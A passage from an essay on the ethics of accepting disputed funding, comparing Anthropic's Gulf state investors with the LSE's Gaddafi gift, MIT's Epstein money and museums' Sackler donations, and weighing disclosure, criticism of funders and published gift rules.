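The LSE gave Saif some respectability, and in May 2010 it invited him to give a public lecture. But he also got plenty from the foreign governments and companies that were courting him. Woolf conceded that if Saif had turned out to be a reformer, people might have praised the LSE for its part in changing Libya. That hope was reasonable at the time, and anyone judging the decision should allow for it. But it was a reason to teach him, which the LSE could have done without asking him for £1.5 million.

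The LSE's standing also suffered. One witness found that the nickname "Libyan School of Economics" had reached a conference in the United States. At MIT, the gifts harmed people who had no part in them. Ethan Zuckerman, who ran a Media Lab centre concerned with social justice, decided to leave. CJR (2019) quotes him as saying it was hard to do such work there "with a straight face".

### The Sacklers and the museums

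Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. Museums kept accepting the family's gifts for another decade, and in 2017 London's Victoria and Albert Museum opened a Sackler Courtyard. Purdue pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. The family members who owned the company have denied wrongdoing.

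The Sackler family's gifts to museums may have led the public to misjudge the family's wrongdoing. Their name was on museum walls but not on pill bottles, so many people knew them only as patrons of the arts. That changed after journalists traced the family's fortune to OxyContin, and after the photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to the drug, led protests inside museums.

In March 2019 the National Portrait Gallery in London and a Sackler trust agreed to drop a £1 million gift. Within days the Tate galleries and the Guggenheim in New York said they would take no more of the family's money. The Metropolitan Museum of Art did the same in May, and removed the Sackler name from its galleries in 2021. The sequence suggests that refusals, like acceptances, can spread from one institution to the next. Protests and many lawsuits were also putting pressure on all the museums at once, so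 the sequence isn't proof. But unlike Harvard's refusal, these were public, and any museum director who wanted to refuse could point to them.

### How much respectability does money buy?

None of these cases shows how much a donor's reputation improved. The closest research is on "sportswashing", in which a government uses sport to improve its image. *International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies* (Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards, 2023) studies Argentina's military government, which hosted the football World Cup in 1978. It compares the times and places of the government's killings and disappearances with the movements of foreign reporters. Repression in the host cities rose before the tournament, fell while the reporters were there, and rose again after they left. So the government cared enough about its image to change when it attacked people, and some of its victims suffered because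 of the tournament. But the study covers only one event in one country, and it did not measure whether foreigners thought better of the government.

Giving may also change how donors see themselves. Vox reports psychologists' view that giving to a good cause can make people feel entitled to do something bad. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Later researchers who corrected for unpublished studies that found no effect got much smaller estimates, some close to zero. Most of the experiments involved small choices by individuals, so they are weak evidence of how a government with a secret police force would behave.

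There is therefore little evidence that any one deal greatly improves a funder's reputation, and a funder with many partners probably gains little from one more. FTX had already bought the naming rights to Miami's basketball arena and a Super Bowl advertisement when Anthropic announced its 2022 round. Few depositors can have trusted Bankman-Fried because of his investment in Anthropic, which had 40 employees. Abu Dhabi likewise had Microsoft and OpenAI as partners before MGX became one of Anthropic's leading investors.

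A safety-focused lab may still be worth more to a funder than its size suggests. If people believe that the lab turns bad actors away, they will treat its acceptance of an investor as evidence of the investor's good character. They would have no reason to do so with a company they thought would take money from anyone. MGX's public praise for Anthropic's safety research would make sense as an attempt to benefit from this effect.

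### Did other labs follow Anthropic?

Anthropic can't have led its main American rivals to take Gulf money, because they took it first. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and both MGX and QIA invested in xAI that December. Tangermann notes that OpenAI had announced its Emirati-backed Stargate project before Amodei's memo leaked. Anthropic named QIA as an investor only in September 2025. OpenAI and xAI have raised more from the Gulf since then, but they would hardly have needed Anthropic's example to go back to investors they already had.

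If anything, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI influenced it, rather than the reverse. Amodei's complaint about a "race to the bottom" suggests that their deals helped to change Anthropic's mind. On that reading, OpenAI and xAI gave scandal, because their example helped lead Anthropic to accept the money.

Anthropic's earlier restraint had no visible effect on its rivals. In March 2024 the press reported that Saudi investors were not welcome to buy FTX's shares in Anthropic. By the end of that year xAI had a Saudi investor as well as the Gulf state funds. This is some evidence that a lab's refusal does not set an example, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single, quiet exclusion. Anthropic published no rule that another lab could have adopted or that a reporter could have held against xAI.

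Smaller companies may be easier to influence. A new safety-focused developer considering a Gulf investor can now tell its staff that Anthropic accepted one, much as the Media Lab employee cited Harvard. No public record shows that this has happened.

### The paper that left out Abu Dhabi

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. It dealt mainly with China and condemned the Chinese Communist Party for using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in the company again that month, and The Intercept pointed out in June that the paper never mentioned the emirate's stake.

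Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI surveillance. He concluded that Anthropic's arguments came more from "a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". Anthropic declined to comment.

The omission is less serious than concealment, because Anthropic had named MGX as a co-lead in February and companies don't usually list their shareholders in policy papers. The Intercept itself thought the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited. The difference between China and the UAE also matters to the paper's argument, since China has its own frontier developers while the UAE depends heavily on American chips and partners.

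But that difference is strategic, and the paper also made a moral case. Using AI to hunt dissidents is as wrong in Abu Dhabi as it is in China. Readers would want to know that the company making the argument was partly owned by a government accused of doing this, and the paper could have told them in one sentence.

Amodei correctly predicted this kind of criticism in his 2025 memo. He called it a "comms headache" and wrote that the media were always looking for hypocrisy while being "very stupid" about the substance. But if critics really are confused about why Gulf money is compatible with Anthropic's principles, the obvious remedy is to explain it to them. Amodei explained it to his staff, but when The Intercept asked about it a year later, the company said nothing.

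### Is hypocrisy a wrong in itself?

A hypocrite condemns others for breaking a standard that he doesn't keep himself. Whether Anthropic fits this description depends on the standard. A lab can take authoritarian states' money on passive terms without contradicting itself if it thinks only that they shouldn't *control* powerful AI, but not if it thinks nobody should help them prosper.

Breaking one's own standard doesn't make it a bad standard. A smoker who warns children about cigarettes is giving them good advice. Tokson lost trust in Anthropic and questioned its motives, but still broadly agreed with its call for restrictions on chip exports to China. A lab that has lost people's trust can still persuade them if they can check its arguments for themselves. This is much harder when the lab warns about dangers that only its own staff have seen, because the public then has little to go on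 except trust.

Hypocrisy, when it is wrong, seems to be wrong because it deceives. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people took condemnation of a fault as a sign that the speaker was free of it. Participants judged hypocrites harshly for giving this false impression, but not people who condemned a fault and admitted to sharing it. The experiments were about individuals, and a company with billions of dollars at stake may get less sympathy. Still, they suggest that Anthropic would have lost little by naming its investor in the paper, and that staying silent was riskier.

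Hypocrisy could also be a symptom of *capture*, in which a funder's interests start to influence what the lab says. The May paper is poor evidence of that. A captured lab would probably praise the UAE or lobby for it to get more chips. Anthropic instead left the subject out, as a merely embarrassed company would, although the funder escapes criticism either way.

People doubt Anthropic for other reasons besides its funders. Just before the listing, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported complaints that the company had retreated from its promises on regulation. It would be hard to separate the credibility Anthropic has lost over Gulf money from the credibility it has lost over its other decisions.

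### Disclosure, criticism and published rules

A lab that has decided to take a disputed funder's money can still limit how its example affects others, but each way of doing so reduces some effects and may make others worse.

| What the lab does | Funder's reputation | Other labs' standards | Public's view of the wrong | Lab's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the funder secret** | Gains less, unless the funder talks | No example to copy, and no scrutiny | Unchanged | Collapses if the secret comes out |
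| **Names the funder and the terms** | May gain | Others can copy the terms or criticise them | May soften | Better protected |
| **Also criticises the funder** | Gains less | Others see that money needn't buy silence | Corrected | Best protected |
| **Publishes rules in advance** | Gains more if the rules are strict | Others have a standard to adopt | Little change | Depends on keeping the rules |

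Lessig's worry about publicity applies to disclosure, since announcing an investor can also advertise it. If the lab issues a press release welcoming a state's fund among distinguished partners, the fund can quote it. A plain register of large investors, listing what each one paid and what rights it received, gives the public more information and the fund much less material for promoting itself.

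Criticising the funder by name is convincing because the lab has something to lose by it. A lab that has taken money from a UAE fund could list the UAE alongside China whenever it describes governments that use AI for surveillance. The fund might then decline to invest again, but if the lab can't take that risk, its investor isn't passive. Cynics could still say that the lab takes the money and criticises the funder to ease its conscience, but their case would be weaker than it is against a lab that takes the money and says nothing.

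Rules about which gifts to accept do the most to stop standards from slipping, provided that someone applies them. MIT set up a committee on gifts in 2007, but it seldom met and never considered Epstein's. Woolf recommended that the LSE adopt a code of ethics and a committee to handle questions about it, but also warned against becoming so cautious that the university turned away money it could properly accept. ProPublica (2019), a nonprofit newsroom that relies on donations, argues that refusing Epstein was easy, but that institutions need rules for the hard cases.

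For a lab, the rules could cover which governments it won't approach, how it checks where money comes from and which rights it never grants. The people who want the money shouldn't decide whether to accept it, as Held in effect did at the LSE. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust could decide. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Joanne Florino in Planned Giving Today* suggests that institutions put a morals clause in their agreements with donors. In a private funding round, such a clause might let the lab buy back an investor's shares at the original price if a court convicts the investor of a serious crime. The clause would have to be in the contract from the start.

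These measures work best for the passive stake, where the lab has nothing to hide and reputation may be most of what the state gains beyond an ordinary return. They can't fix a stake with conditions, because disclosing that a lab sells model access to a secret police force doesn't stop the sale. With stolen money, the priority is to stop making the thief look respectable as soon as there is good reason for suspicion, since other people may be about to trust him with their savings. A rival such as Google gains little from a lab's good name, so taking its money mainly puts the lab's own credibility at risk. A lab that calls the AI race reckless while taking money from one of the competitors should expect people to ask which companies it means, and it should be ready to name its own shareholder.
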